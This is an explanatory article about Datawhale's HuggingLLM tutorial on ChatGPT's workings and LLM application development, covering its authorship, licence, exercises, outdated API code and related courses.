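# HuggingLLM: Datawhale's Chinese tutorial on how ChatGPT works and how to build applications with language models

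## The project, its authors and the book

HuggingLLM is a free Chinese-language tutorial that outlines how ChatGPT works and then shows readers how to write programs that send text to a language model over the internet and use the reply. It is for people who can program a little but have never studied language processing. Datawhale, a Chinese community for people learning artificial intelligence, has kept the tutorial on GitHub, a code-sharing website, since April 2023. Learners call both the tutorial and its later printed edition the Butterfly Book (蝴蝶书). The name HuggingLLM resembles that of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models, but the project is Datawhale's.

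Datawhale started in 2018 and describes itself as an open-source organisation focused on AI, with the motto "for the learner". By July 2026 it had 216 public repositories (project folders) on GitHub. It offers a study plan for beginners and a guide for anyone who wants to start a new project under its name. It also runs study groups, in which learners take the same course together. In *【学习笔记】李宏毅2019ML课程-Note1*, the blogger superlova gives a typical reason for joining one. Superlova had taken machine learning in graduate school, found gaps after starting work, and used a Datawhale group to review the basics with others.

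### Basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which enables it to write and answer questions. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word, part of a word or a Chinese character. 李's slide deck *简明的ChatGPT原理介绍* ("a concise introduction to how ChatGPT works") reduces the process to a few lines of code. The input is the question "What is your name?" as a short list of words, followed by a marker for the end of the question. Each pass through a loop produces one token from everything before it. 李 adds that this does not make the models simple, since a programmer also writes code one key at a time.

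A prompt is the text a person or program gives a model to tell it what to do. *ChatGPT 提示词*, a textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, divides a prompt into an instruction, background, input data and an indication of the desired output. In the chapter's example, the user explains that they label place names for a living (background), asks the model to pick out the place names in a text (instruction), and pastes in a story about a journey from Chongqing to Dongguan (input).

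An API lets a program send prompts to a model on someone else's servers and receive its output. Each request includes a key that identifies the account, and the provider usually charges by the number of tokens. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) gives its students and staff a web page for chatting with ChatGPT, and its guide for Python programmers recommends the API to those who want to do more. The difference matters most for repetitive tasks. Someone with a thousand customer reviews to sort would have to paste them into a chat page by hand, whereas a short program can send them through the API one after another and store the answers in a table. HuggingLLM teaches readers to work with models through the API.

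A GitHub star is a user's bookmark for a project. Stars measure attention, and a person can star a tutorial without reading it.

### How the project began

HuggingLLM traces back to a blogger who writes as 长琴 (Changqin). It is fairly clear that the same person publishes software as hscspring. A mirror of 长琴's blog has a copyright line in the name of hscspring, and its subject tags include promptlog, pararun and lightinfer, which are also the names of three of the 17 packages listed under hscspring on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The other packages include one for cleaning up text before and after processing and one for fine-tuning chat models (training an existing model further on examples of one task).

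长琴 had been writing about language processing since 2017. The early posts are mostly chapter-by-chapter notes on textbooks, and later ones cover research papers. As late as 2022, several posts dealt with named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in a text. For a specialist, this usually meant choosing a model design, collecting labelled examples and training the model. The example in the Tsinghua chapter does a version of the same job with a paragraph of instructions. That change made a course for non-specialists worth writing, and 长琴's posts from the start of 2023 follow the change closely.

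| Date in 2023 | Post or event | Meaning of the title |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | GPT3 和它的 In-Context Learning | GPT-3 and its in-context learning |
| 25 January | ChatGPT Prompt工程:设计、实践与思考 | ChatGPT prompt engineering: design, practice and reflections |
| 31 January | ChatGPT Prompt 示例 | Examples of ChatGPT prompts |
| 19 February | ChatGPT 标注指南:任务、数据与规范 | A guide to labelling for ChatGPT: tasks, data and standards |
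| 21 February | ChatGPT 影响冲击:职业、行业与产业 | ChatGPT's impact on occupations, trades and industries |
| 11 April | Datawhale's repository opens on GitHub | |
| 15 April | ChatGPT 基础科普:知其一点所以然 | ChatGPT basics for the public: knowing a little of why it works |
| 22 April | ChatGPT 开发指南:Hugging LLM Hugging Future | A ChatGPT development guide: Hugging LLM, Hugging Future |

The first post is about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. The February post on labelling covers the part of ChatGPT's training in which people write and rank sample answers.

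On 1 March 2023, OpenAI opened an API to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then powered its ChatGPT chat page, at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. HuggingLLM's exercises call this model. The project's repository appeared six weeks later, in April, according to *HuggingLLM, Hugging Future*, ecosyste.ms' public record of the project's details on GitHub. The founders have not linked the repository to the API's release, but the timing would explain why they moved from posts on how to phrase a prompt to a guide for developers.

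### Who wrote it

长琴 was close to the project from its first days. The post of 22 April, published eleven days after the repository opened, is tagged "HuggingLLM", and the second half of its title is nearly identical to the repository's one-line description, "HuggingLLM, Hugging Future". The post from a week earlier is tagged with the successive GPT models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rated higher. The tutorial opens by explaining how ChatGPT works, which requires covering these same topics. The two April posts are quite possibly early versions of its first chapters.

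This evidence does not show that 长琴 led the project, since either a founder or a contributor could have announced it on a personal blog. According to SourcePulse's *hugging-llm*, a third-party summary of the repository, Datawhale members lead the work and the project credits a group of core contributors. The summary does not include their names or roles, so it remains unclear who wrote which chapter. Readers can check the repository's history on GitHub, which records the account that made each change to each file, although a single account sometimes uploads text that several people wrote.

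The founders' aim is better documented than their roles. According to SourcePulse, the aim is to make LLMs understandable to a broad public, including people who don't work in language processing or algorithms, so that they can build their own products and services.

### The printed book

The printed Butterfly Book came after the online tutorial. SourcePulse and ecosyste.ms describe the repository but don't list the book, so its title, authors, publisher, date and ISBN are best taken from its copyright page or a library catalogue. The nickname alone is a poor way to identify the book, because Chinese readers give such names to many technical books. Datawhale also has a Pumpkin Book (南瓜书), which works through the formulas in a machine-learning textbook known as the Watermelon Book.

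It is also unclear how much the printed text differs from the online one. Contributors could keep correcting the online version, and ecosyste.ms records its last change on 8 March 2025, but a printed copy keeps the code it went to press with. This is a real drawback for a course built on other companies' APIs, so it is worth checking the book's examples against the repository before typing them in.

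### Readers, prerequisites and videos

According to SourcePulse, readers need some grounding in programming or experience of a software project, as well as access to a model, either OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo or one from a Chinese provider. Access can be difficult because OpenAI does not offer its API in mainland China, where most of the tutorial's readers presumably live. To address this, the project includes guidance on two Chinese model families, Zhipu's GLM and Alibaba's Qwen. The tutorial is free, but calls to a model usually are not, so learners can expect to pay small charges or use a trial allowance.

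The suggested pace is two to three days a chapter. Most chapters, though not the one on text reasoning, take six to eight hours of work. Learners finish by building their own application or demonstration. Much of the material is in Jupyter notebooks, which mix explanation with code that the reader can run and change, so learners who only read would miss a good part of the course.

HuggingLLM states that it is not for people who want to study the underlying algorithms or develop an LLM from scratch, and it warns that real applications can bring complications that its examples leave out. Readers who hope to train models will find its introduction to ChatGPT useful as orientation but will need another course. This limit is reasonable, since calling a model and training one require largely different skills, and a course that tried to teach both in a few weeks would probably teach neither well.

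Companion videos are on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, and people can read the text in a browser on its documentation site. Both are in Chinese. A reader who relies on machine translation can follow the code and most of the explanation, but a model may respond differently to translated example prompts, so its outputs will not always match the printed ones.

### What the licence allows

HuggingLLM is licensed under Creative Commons CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Anyone who shares the material must credit the authors, link to the licence and mark any changes (BY, attribution), and must not use it mainly for commercial gain (NC, non-commercial). If they share an altered version, they must release it under the same licence or a compatible one (SA, share-alike). The ecosyste.ms record lists the licence only as "other", which is consistent with this, since GitHub automatically recognises a fixed set of common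 licences and files the rest under that label.

A teacher at a school or university may copy chapters for a class, put them on a course website, cut them, add exercises or translate them into English without asking permission. A translation counts as an altered version, so a teacher who shares it must do so under the same terms and cannot forbid colleagues to reuse it. The terms are less clear when fees are involved. Ordinary tuition at a public university is unlikely to be a problem, but a private training firm that sells a course based on the notebooks is doing what the noncommercial (NC) condition is meant to prevent.

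A company has less freedom to use the material. Its engineers may read the tutorial and apply what they learn, because copyright protects the text and code, not the methods behind them. They may not copy the notebooks' code into a product the company sells. This is a small obstacle in practice, since the code that calls a model is short and the providers publish their own examples, often on less restrictive terms. It is less clear whether a company may use the chapters for in-house training. The licence restricts uses by their purpose, not by who the user is, and lawyers can argue either way about whether training staff serves commercial advantage. A firm that wants certainty can ask the contributors for permission.

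These conditions do not bind the copyright owners. They can license a publisher to sell a printed edition while the online version stays free, though each contributor would normally have to agree for their own part. The repository's licence does not automatically cover the Bilibili videos or the printed book, so a teacher who wants to copy from either should check the terms stated there.

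## What the tutorial teaches, from ChatGPT's training to working applications

HuggingLLM first explains how ChatGPT works, then applies a model to different kinds of tasks in turn, and ends with engineering topics such as evaluation and safety. SourcePulse lists the tasks as question answering, classification, text generation and reasoning. A chapter on similarity matching covers question answering, and the next covers classifying sentences and words. A later chapter covers ChatGPT's defects.

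One learner's blog post, *Datawhale蝴蝶书|Chapter 2 相似匹配学习笔记*, gives a good idea of how the tutorial teaches. It reproduces nearly all of the classification chapter with its code and outputs, and adds the learner's own comments and fixes from April 2024. The post is titled as chapter 2, but the text is chapter 3.

### How ChatGPT works

The opening chapter probably runs from the Transformer, the neural network design behind all GPT models, to InstructGPT and RLHF, judging by the tags on 长琴's post of 15 April 2023. To predict the next token, a Transformer uses all the earlier tokens that fit in its input.

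The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

Suppose the text so far is "She ate the noodles with" and the vocabulary has only three words. "Chopsticks" scores 2, "friends" 1 and "yesterday" 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

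Training uses the same probabilities. If the next word in the training text is "friends", the error is −ln(0.24), or about 1.4. If it were "chopsticks", the error would be only 0.4. After each comparison, the training program slightly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to make the right word more likely. The right answer is always the next word in the text, so nobody has to label the text, and developers can use enormous amounts of it.

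According to slides from Tsinghua University's KEG research group, the GPT models grew from 110 million parameters in 2018 (GPT-1) to 1.5 billion in 2019 (GPT-2) and 175 billion in 2020 (GPT-3). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-1 separately for each task, but GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning, and GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. HuggingLLM relies on this last ability throughout, since its learners mostly change the prompt rather than the model.

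GPT-3 still only continued text, so it might follow a question with more questions. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described that training in their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.

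Next, people ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.73. When people did prefer A, training widens the gap between the two scores. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare.

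The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The researchers also penalised the language model for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations, since it could otherwise drift into strange text that the reward model overrates.

Human evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, the reward model learns what people rate highly, and people can still rate a fluent answer highly when it contains a mistake.

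HuggingLLM keeps the theory light. In the classification chapter, readers learn what GPT stands for, then that they only need to know it as the name of a large model. The same chapter demonstrates a classifier by multiplying 32 random numbers by a table of random weights, which gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04 for three categories. The text explains how training would correct the weights, but the code doesn't include that step. Readers should learn what each stage is for, but not how to carry it out.

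### Similarity matching

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In this chapter, the learner sends texts to the embedding API, stores the resulting lists and compares new texts with them. The main use is answering customers' questions from a list of prepared answers. The program finds the stored question closest to the customer's and returns its answer word for word, though it can pick the wrong answer.

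A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The program treats the two lists as vectors. It multiplies them position by position, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The following illustration uses two numbers per text, whereas the tutorial's real embeddings have 1,536. Each pair of numbers is a vector of length 1, so the division doesn't change the result.

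| Stored question | Embedding | Score for "I forgot my password" (0.6, 0.8) | Score for "How do I close my account?" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I reset my password? | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| When are you open? | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −0.6 |

For the forgotten password, the first score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the second is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so the program correctly returns the instructions for resetting a password. Neither stored question fits the customer who wants to close an account, but the password question still scores highest, at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would reject this match and could pass the customer to a person. It would wrongly send the password instructions if the threshold were 0.5. But a threshold that is too high rejects good matches with unusual wording.

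Real scores can be much closer together. In an exercise in the classification chapter, a question about the men's high jump at the Tokyo Olympics scores 0.903 against the right article, 0.883 against the one on the long jump, and 0.861 against the one on the 110 metres hurdles. Even a threshold of 0.85 would let all three through, so a developer has to choose the threshold by testing real questions, including some that have no stored answer.

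### Classifying sentences and words

The classification chapter covers two kinds of task. One assigns a category to a whole sentence, such as whether a review is positive or whether a customer is asking about a price or an address. The other labels each token. In 刘亦菲出演天龙八部 ("Liu Yifei stars in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*"), the labels mark the first three characters as a person, the last four as a title, and the middle two ("stars in") as neither.

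Learners use two API calls for both kinds. The completion call continues a piece of text, and the chat call returns a reply to a list of messages. A prompt can describe the task alone (zero-shot) or include a few solved examples (few-shot). In one few-shot prompt, the learner labels "I'm really happy today" as positive and "I'm not in a good mood" as negative, then adds "We are happy young people" without a label. The model returns "positive". The tutorial sensibly advises learners to be specific, define technical terms, state the desired output and give examples of it.

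A longer exercise sorts Chinese news headlines from CLUE, a public collection of language tests. The data has 10,000 headlines in 15 categories, but HuggingLLM drops the stock market category because it has only 45 headlines. The learner's notes show how the two calls handled three of the headlines.

| Headline | Category in the data | Chat call | Completion call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for the second line of a couplet | Culture | Culture | Entertainment |
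| Israeli air strikes on Iranian military targets | Military | Military | Military |
| Farmers losing 300 yuan on every pig sold | Finance | Agriculture | Society |

The pig headline shows a problem with the data as much as with the model. HuggingLLM treats agriculture as a reasonable answer, and many readers would agree, but a test based on these labels would count it as an error.

For real errors, HuggingLLM suggests few-shot prompts or fine-tuning. With hundreds of categories, a few-shot prompt becomes too long even with one example per category. The tutorial therefore uses embeddings to find the stored headlines most similar to the new one and puts only those in the prompt.

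For fine-tuning, the learner prepares a file of headlines with their categories and uploads it. The provider trains a private copy of the model and returns a name for it, which the learner uses in the ordinary API call. HuggingLLM uses only 500 headlines, to save time and money, and holds some back for testing. The resulting model classifies 63% of the held-back headlines correctly. This is far better than guessing, since the largest of the 14 remaining categories makes up less than a tenth of the sample. HuggingLLM attributes the errors to the small amount of data.

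The exercise doesn't test the ordinary chat prompt on the same held-back headlines, which is the comparison that would matter most. Without it, a learner cannot tell whether fine-tuning was worth the money. The fine-tuned model also puts the pig headline under agriculture. For anyone who insists on finance, HuggingLLM suggests adding that headline to the training data. This would probably fix the one headline, but it wouldn't show how the model classifies others.

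Fine-tuning for entity recognition works in much the same way, except that each training example pairs a text with a list of the names in it. The sample text is a news item about British travel rules, and its list includes "Portugal", "UK" and "Nepal mutation". HuggingLLM leaves the training as an exercise and recommends trying it on specialist terms and comparing the results before and after fine-tuning.

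HuggingLLM does not recommend a language model for everything. According to the tutorial, there is no reason to replace an existing classifier that already works very well, but the API may be the better choice for a new project or for a developer without a background in language processing.

### Questions about documents

The same chapter combines embeddings and prompts in a program that answers questions from a collection of documents. *最新ChatGPT GPT-4 NLU实战之文档问答类ChatPDF功能(附ipynb与python源码及视频)*, a post in a blog series based on Datawhale's guide, compares this exercise to ChatPDF, Mathis Lichtenberger's app for asking questions about an uploaded PDF.

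The learner starts with 3,964 passages about the Olympics, gets an embedding for each and loads them into Qdrant, a database for searching embeddings. For each question, the program finds the five closest passages and copies them into the prompt, closest first, stopping before the total exceeds 500 tokens. For the high jump question, only the high jump and long jump passages fit. The prompt includes an instruction to answer from these passages, or to reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The model correctly names Gianmarco Tamberi and Mutaz Essa Barshim, who shared the gold medal.

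The learner also asks for the tallest mountain in the world. The search has no threshold, so it still returns three passages, one on sport climbing and two on ski mountaineering. The model replies that it doesn't know. The prompt's instruction makes up for the poor search here, but one success doesn't show that it always will. A nearly right passage, such as one about the wrong year's final, would be a harder test.

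This method suits facts that change, because the owner can replace a document without training anything. Fine-tuning better suits a consistent task with many labelled examples, like the headlines.

### The food-ordering bot

The chapter's last project is a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings. Traditional chatbots have separate parts for understanding the customer, deciding what to do next and writing the reply, but this one uses a single prompt for all three. The prompt instructs the model to get a phone number, the number of diners and the time of the meal, and to end each reply with these details in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The program sends the whole conversation with each request and stops when it has all three details or after about ten turns.

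In the sample conversation, the customer gives a phone number, says there will be five people, asks the bot to wait, and then chooses 7 p.m. the next day. The program then saves the booking in a small database. The customer is named 长琴, and the records date from 8 April 2023, three days before the repository opened.

HuggingLLM's main criticism is that the API is a little slow, but the code has other weaknesses that would be useful for a learner to find. When the customer asks the bot to wait, the model leaves out the JSON, and the program copes only because it still has the details from the previous turn. If the model left those details out of its first reply, the program would crash. The code also saves the bot's messages in the customer's column and the customer's messages in the bot's. It stores the meal time in the database as "7 p.m. tomorrow", so the restaurant would have to check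 the date of the conversation to know which day to expect the guests.

### Text generation and reasoning

In text generation, the model writes something new, such as a summary or a product description. Text reasoning means drawing a conclusion that a text doesn't state directly. HuggingLLM says the chat call can handle almost any language task, including these two. Embeddings can find useful background material, but they can't write the answer, so the result depends mostly on the prompt.

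Settings matter more here than in classification. The temperature setting controls how varied the output is by dividing the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the noodle example, "chopsticks" has a probability of 0.67 at the default temperature of 1, which rises to 0.87 at 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. The tutorial's code uses 0 for several classification exercises and 0.2 for the ordering bot. A learner who wants ten different slogans would need a higher temperature. The frequency penalty setting makes the model less likely to repeat itself.

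A common technique for reasoning is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. 长琴 had already written about this area in January 2023, in a post on combining several model calls to solve a problem. The tutorial lists asking a language model to do mathematics as a beginner's mistake, which was fair advice for gpt-3.5-turbo but is out of date for current models.

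### Evaluation, safety and limits

The classification chapter already covers some safety measures. Before the ordering bot replies to a message, the program sends the message to OpenAI's moderation service and ends the conversation if it is flagged as harmful. If the API fails, the bot tells the customer that a person will be in touch. HuggingLLM warns that a bot can give an unsuitable answer even with restrictions, yet the code checks only what the customer writes. A public service should also check the bot's replies.

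HuggingLLM advises developers to consider response times, reliability, the number of simultaneous users, maintenance and cost before launch. It also warns against building too much too early, since a service with fewer than 10,000 users does not need a system spread over many machines. The learner who wrote the notes says this passage is hard to follow without work experience.

The exercises include limited evaluation. Except with the fine-tuned classifier, the learner mostly tries a few inputs and looks at the outputs. This shows that a program runs, but measuring how often it fails requires a larger set of test questions with known answers.

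In *ChatGPT的工作原理、关键技术及未来发展趋势*, 秦涛, 杜尚恒, 常元元 and colleagues (2024) attribute ChatGPT's factual errors and weakness in specialist fields to the way it generates text from probabilities. A likely continuation can still be false. They suggest adding expert knowledge from outside the model, which the document exercise does in a simple form.

### Depth, pace and the final project

HuggingLLM largely teaches people to call an API without really understanding the model. This is intentional, because the tutorial is meant to help people outside the field build things. After explaining how classifiers work, it tells readers that a rough idea is enough, and it refers anyone who wants the details to Datawhale's other language-processing courses. The lack of instruction on testing is a more serious weakness, because people who build applications need to test them whether or not they understand the algorithms.

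At the suggested pace, the principles chapter and the four task chapters take 10 to 15 days, with two to four hours of work on most of them.

A program that answers questions about the learner's own documents would be a good choice for the required final project, because it uses both embeddings and prompts, and the learner already knows the right answers.

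## Using the tutorial now: outdated code, reception and later Datawhale courses

Much of HuggingLLM's original code no longer runs. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo, which most of the exercises use. It had already retired the tutorial's completion models and fine-tuning commands. Most repairs take a few minutes, but the fine-tuning exercise is harder to fix because OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune its models.

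### What to change in the code

The shutdown dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models. The embedding model's status as of 26 November 2026 comes from *OpenAI API models* on endoflife.date, an independent tracker. The table covers both the tutorial's code and one learner's replacements from April 2024.

| Model or code | Status | What to use now |
|---|---|---|
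| gpt-3.5-turbo | Shut down 23 October 2026 | gpt-5.6-terra or another current model |
| text-davinci-003 | Shut down 4 January 2024 | The chat call with a current model |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, davinci-002 | Shut down 28 September 2026 | The chat call with a current model |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Still available | text-embedding-3-small for new projects |
| `openai.ChatCompletion.create` | Gone from the Python package since November 2023 | `client.chat.completions.create` |
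| `fine_tunes` commands | Shut down 4 January 2024 | Labelled examples in the prompt, or an open model |

OpenAI recommends gpt-5.6-terra as the replacement for gpt-3.5-turbo. The model that older blog posts often suggest, gpt-4o-mini, will shut down on 14 January 2027, together with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of this, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Learners will probably have to change the model name again, which is easier if it is set once at the top of the program.

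The old call style stopped working when OpenAI released version 1.0 of its Python package. A program now creates a client and calls the model through it:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

MODEL = "gpt-5.6-terra"
client = OpenAI()
response = client.chat.completions.create(model=MODEL, messages=messages)
answer = response.choices[0].message.content
```

Here `messages` is the same list that the tutorial's chat exercises use. For a completion exercise, the learner puts the old prompt into a single chat message.

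A partial update can make the code harder to run. The learner's notes from April 2024, *Datawhale蝴蝶书|Chapter 2 相似匹配学习笔记*, define one function for the completion call and another for the chat call, each five times. Six of the ten definitions use the old style and four use the new one, so no single version of the package can run the notes from top to bottom. Datawhale may have cleaned up its own copy since then, so it's best to start from the repository.

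The tutorial's settings can also cause problems with newer models. Many of these models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and it counts towards the output limit. The headline exercise sets that limit to ten tokens, which may leave no room for an answer. Some models also reject the temperature setting, or require `max_completion_tokens` instead of the tutorial's `max_tokens`. The easiest fix is to delete these settings, get the exercise running and add back the ones that the model accepts.

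The food-ordering bot needs more care because its code depends on the exact layout of each reply. It splits the reply at line breaks and reads the second part as JSON, so an extra line before the JSON crashes the program. It also removes the label 给用户的回复 ("reply to the user") with Python's `strip`, which deletes any of the label's characters from both ends of the text. A reply that begins 用餐时间 ("time of the meal") would reach the customer as 餐时间, because 用 is also in the label. Replacing `strip` with `removeprefix` solves this.

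OpenAI suggests asking Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to a new model. This would probably work well on code as short as the tutorial's, but a learner who fixes at least one exercise by hand will understand the rest better.

### Embeddings

The embedding exercises can keep using text-embedding-ada-002 for now, but text-embedding-3-small is better and cheaper. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*, the newer model scores 44.0% on a multilingual search test, against 31.4% for the older one. The gain on a set of English tasks is much smaller, from 61.0% to 62.3%. The newer model costs $0.02 per million tokens, while OpenAI's *text-embedding-ada-002* page lists the older one at $0.10.

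Vercel, a company that resells access to models, points out that embeddings from different models are not compatible, so anyone who switches has to convert all the stored texts again. Both models return 1,536 numbers by default, so a database will accept a mixture without any error and return bad matches. If the 3,964 Olympics passages average 300 tokens, converting them again with the newer model costs about two cents. A similarity threshold that suited the old model also needs to be tested again.

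### The fine-tuning exercise

By April 2024, the tutorial's fine-tuning commands no longer worked. The learner uploaded the same headlines through OpenAI's newer `fine_tuning.jobs` call and trained davinci-002, which accepted the tutorial's prompt-and-answer pairs. To train gpt-3.5-turbo, the learner would have had to rewrite every example as a conversation.

The training finished with an error of 0.00 on the training examples and 6.6 on the held-back headlines. An error of 6.6 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.1%. The gap suggests the model had mostly memorised its examples, and the learner blamed the small amount of data. The command for downloading the results had also expired, and the learner's substitute could not show accuracy. The tutorial's figure of 63% therefore most likely comes from its authors' earlier run.

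This fix worked for six months, until OpenAI stopped new training of davinci-002 on 28 October 2024. On 7 May 2026 the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

The exercise is still worth reading for how it prepares data and holds some back for testing. To classify headlines today, a learner can use the tutorial's few-shot method, with similar labelled headlines as examples in the prompt. Datawhale's self-llm course is better for practising fine-tuning, because learners train open models and run them themselves.

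### The route through Chinese APIs

OpenAI has never offered its API in mainland China, but for a time some developers there used it anyway. In June 2024 it told developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries and territories starting 9 July. That summer, the block alone could have caused working code copied from the April notes to fail for a learner in China.

HuggingLLM's alternative is to install `zhipuai`, Zhipu's Python package for GLM, or `dashscope`, Alibaba's package for Qwen. The blog post *【大模型API调用初尝试一】智谱AI && 通义千问* demonstrates both. With `zhipuai`, a program creates a client much as it does with OpenAI's package, while `dashscope` has its own commands. The blogger warns that writing the API key directly into the code can leak it. People often share notebooks, so it's safer to store the key in an environment variable.

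Both companies now also accept requests in OpenAI's format, which makes their models simpler to call. *zz【大模型】Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM的API接口调用(官方示例+LangChain示例)* calls Qwen with the `openai` package, changing only `base_url`, the address that receives the requests. *LiteLLM*, a guide to a tool that connects programs to many providers, does the same for GLM. A learner can keep the code shown above and change the key, the address and the model's name. For most people this is better than the tutorial's route, since the same program can switch providers later.

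Two exercises need further changes. The Olympics exercise needs a Chinese embedding model. CNLLM, a Python package for calling Chinese models, lists embedding-3 for GLM and text-embedding-v4 for Qwen. The exercise sets up its database for 1,536 numbers per text, and this setting has to match how many the new model produces.

The ordering bot still sends each customer message to OpenAI's moderation service. Without a valid OpenAI key, the service's reply lacks the field the program looks for, and the bot crashes after the customer's first message. Learners can remove the moderation check while experimenting, but a public service would need a replacement. Some providers may also reject the bot's opening request because it contains instructions but no customer message. Adding a short greeting as the customer's first message should fix this.

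### Which errors mean that code is outdated

Not every failure is due to the tutorial's age.

| Error or symptom | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| "no longer supported in openai>=1.0.0" | Old call style |
| "does not exist or you do not have access to it" | Retired model, mistyped name or an account without access |
| "Unsupported parameter" | A setting that the newer model doesn't accept |
| "Country, region, or territory not supported" | The learner's location |
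| Invalid key or exceeded quota | The account or its payment |
| `NameError` for `get_embedding` | The learner's notes call this function before defining it |

Learners will probably see the message about a missing model most often. It appears in the title of a July 2026 thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum about an audio model that OpenAI was retiring. A program can check whether a model is gone by requesting the API's list of models, where some entries include a shutdown date.

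Learners may also blame old code for problems that have other causes. The learner tried many times to reach the Qdrant database through Docker, a program that runs other software in isolation, and decided the code must be too old. But Docker often has connection problems on Windows even with current software. The tutorial includes a line, switched off by default, that runs Qdrant inside the Python program without Docker.

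### Lessons that do not depend on the model

The tutorial's design advice has aged better than its code. It recommends keeping a program's main logic separate from any particular tool, so that changing the tool means rewriting only a small connecting part. This advice is about databases but applies equally to models. The tutorial's own exercises would have been easier to update if they had followed it, as nine of the ten functions in the learner's notes have a model's name written into them.

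Finding relevant passages and putting them in the prompt also works with any model. HuggingLLM extends this method to long conversations, where the program stores every turn and retrieves the ones that matter for the next reply. This is still useful even when the model could read the entire conversation, because long prompts cost more.

The tutorial's token limits need updating. The classification chapter gives 2,048 or 4,096 tokens as the usual limit for a prompt and its answer together, but current models accept far more. In the Olympics exercise, the five passages for the high jump question total about 830 tokens, so raising the limit from 500 tokens to 1,000 would fit them all.

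The advice on prompts is mostly sound too. The learner adds a few tips, such as stating a request directly and avoiding negative instructions. These are one person's impressions of gpt-3.5-turbo and would be worth retesting on a newer model.

### Stars, forks and maintenance

HuggingLLM gained most of its stars in its first two years. ecosyste.ms recorded 2,954 stars and 383 forks (users' own copies of the repository) on 3 April 2025, almost two years after the project began. By May 2026, SourcePulse counted 3,063 stars, seven of them from the previous 30 days. The average fell from more than 120 new stars a month before April 2025 to about eight a month over the next 13 months.

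People rarely remove their stars, so the total is a poor measure of how many learners use the tutorial now. It also leaves out anyone who only watched the videos or bought the book. Forks are slightly better evidence, because some people make one to work through the exercises, but many never use their copy again.

SourcePulse lists the repository's last change as "8 months ago", which suggests about September 2025. ecosyste.ms gives 8 March 2025, but it last updated its record in April 2025, so it could not have included a later change. The repository's own history will show the exact date.

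Both dates are too early to reflect the shutdown of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI announced in April 2026. SourcePulse also found no new issues (problem reports) or proposed changes in the 30 days before its May 2026 count, so a learner who reports a bug may wait a while for an answer.

### How learners responded

The learner's notes are the most detailed response. The learner found the explanations clear enough to extend with worked examples and wrote a shorter version of the Olympics program. This version has a bug of its own: it sets up the database for 768 numbers per text, but the embedding model returns 1,536. The learner also enjoyed some surprising results, such as the chat model classifying a headline better than the completion model.

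Other responses are less detailed. A blogger based a series of posts on the guide. Two public lists of AI resources on GitHub include the project, and one of them gives its nickname and links to the videos. This shows that people found the tutorial worth sharing, though the list entries are not reviews.

Douban, a Chinese site for book and film reviews, is a sensible place to look for opinions of the printed book. Reviews written after October 2026 would be the most useful, because earlier readers could still run more of the code.

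### Choosing among Datawhale's courses

Datawhale has several newer courses on language models, and most people starting now will want at least one of them. The starting years in the table are approximate.

| Course | Started | What learners do | What they need first | Overlap with HuggingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-cookbook | 2023 | Follow Andrew Ng's courses on prompts and applications in Chinese | Basic Python | Large |
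| llm-universe | 2023–24 | Build an assistant that answers from personal documents | Basic Python | Large |
| so-large-lm | 2023 | Study the theory of large models | Some machine learning | The chapter on how ChatGPT works |
| self-llm | 2023 | Run and fine-tune open models on Linux | Python, the command line and a suitable graphics card, owned or rented | Fine-tuning |
| tiny-universe | 2024 | Build small versions of a model and its tools by hand | Python and deep learning | Document search |
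| Happy-LLM | 2025 | Build and train a small model | Python and preferably some deep learning | Theory and document search |
| hello-agents | 2025 | Build agents from scratch | Python and a basic idea of how LLMs work | Small |

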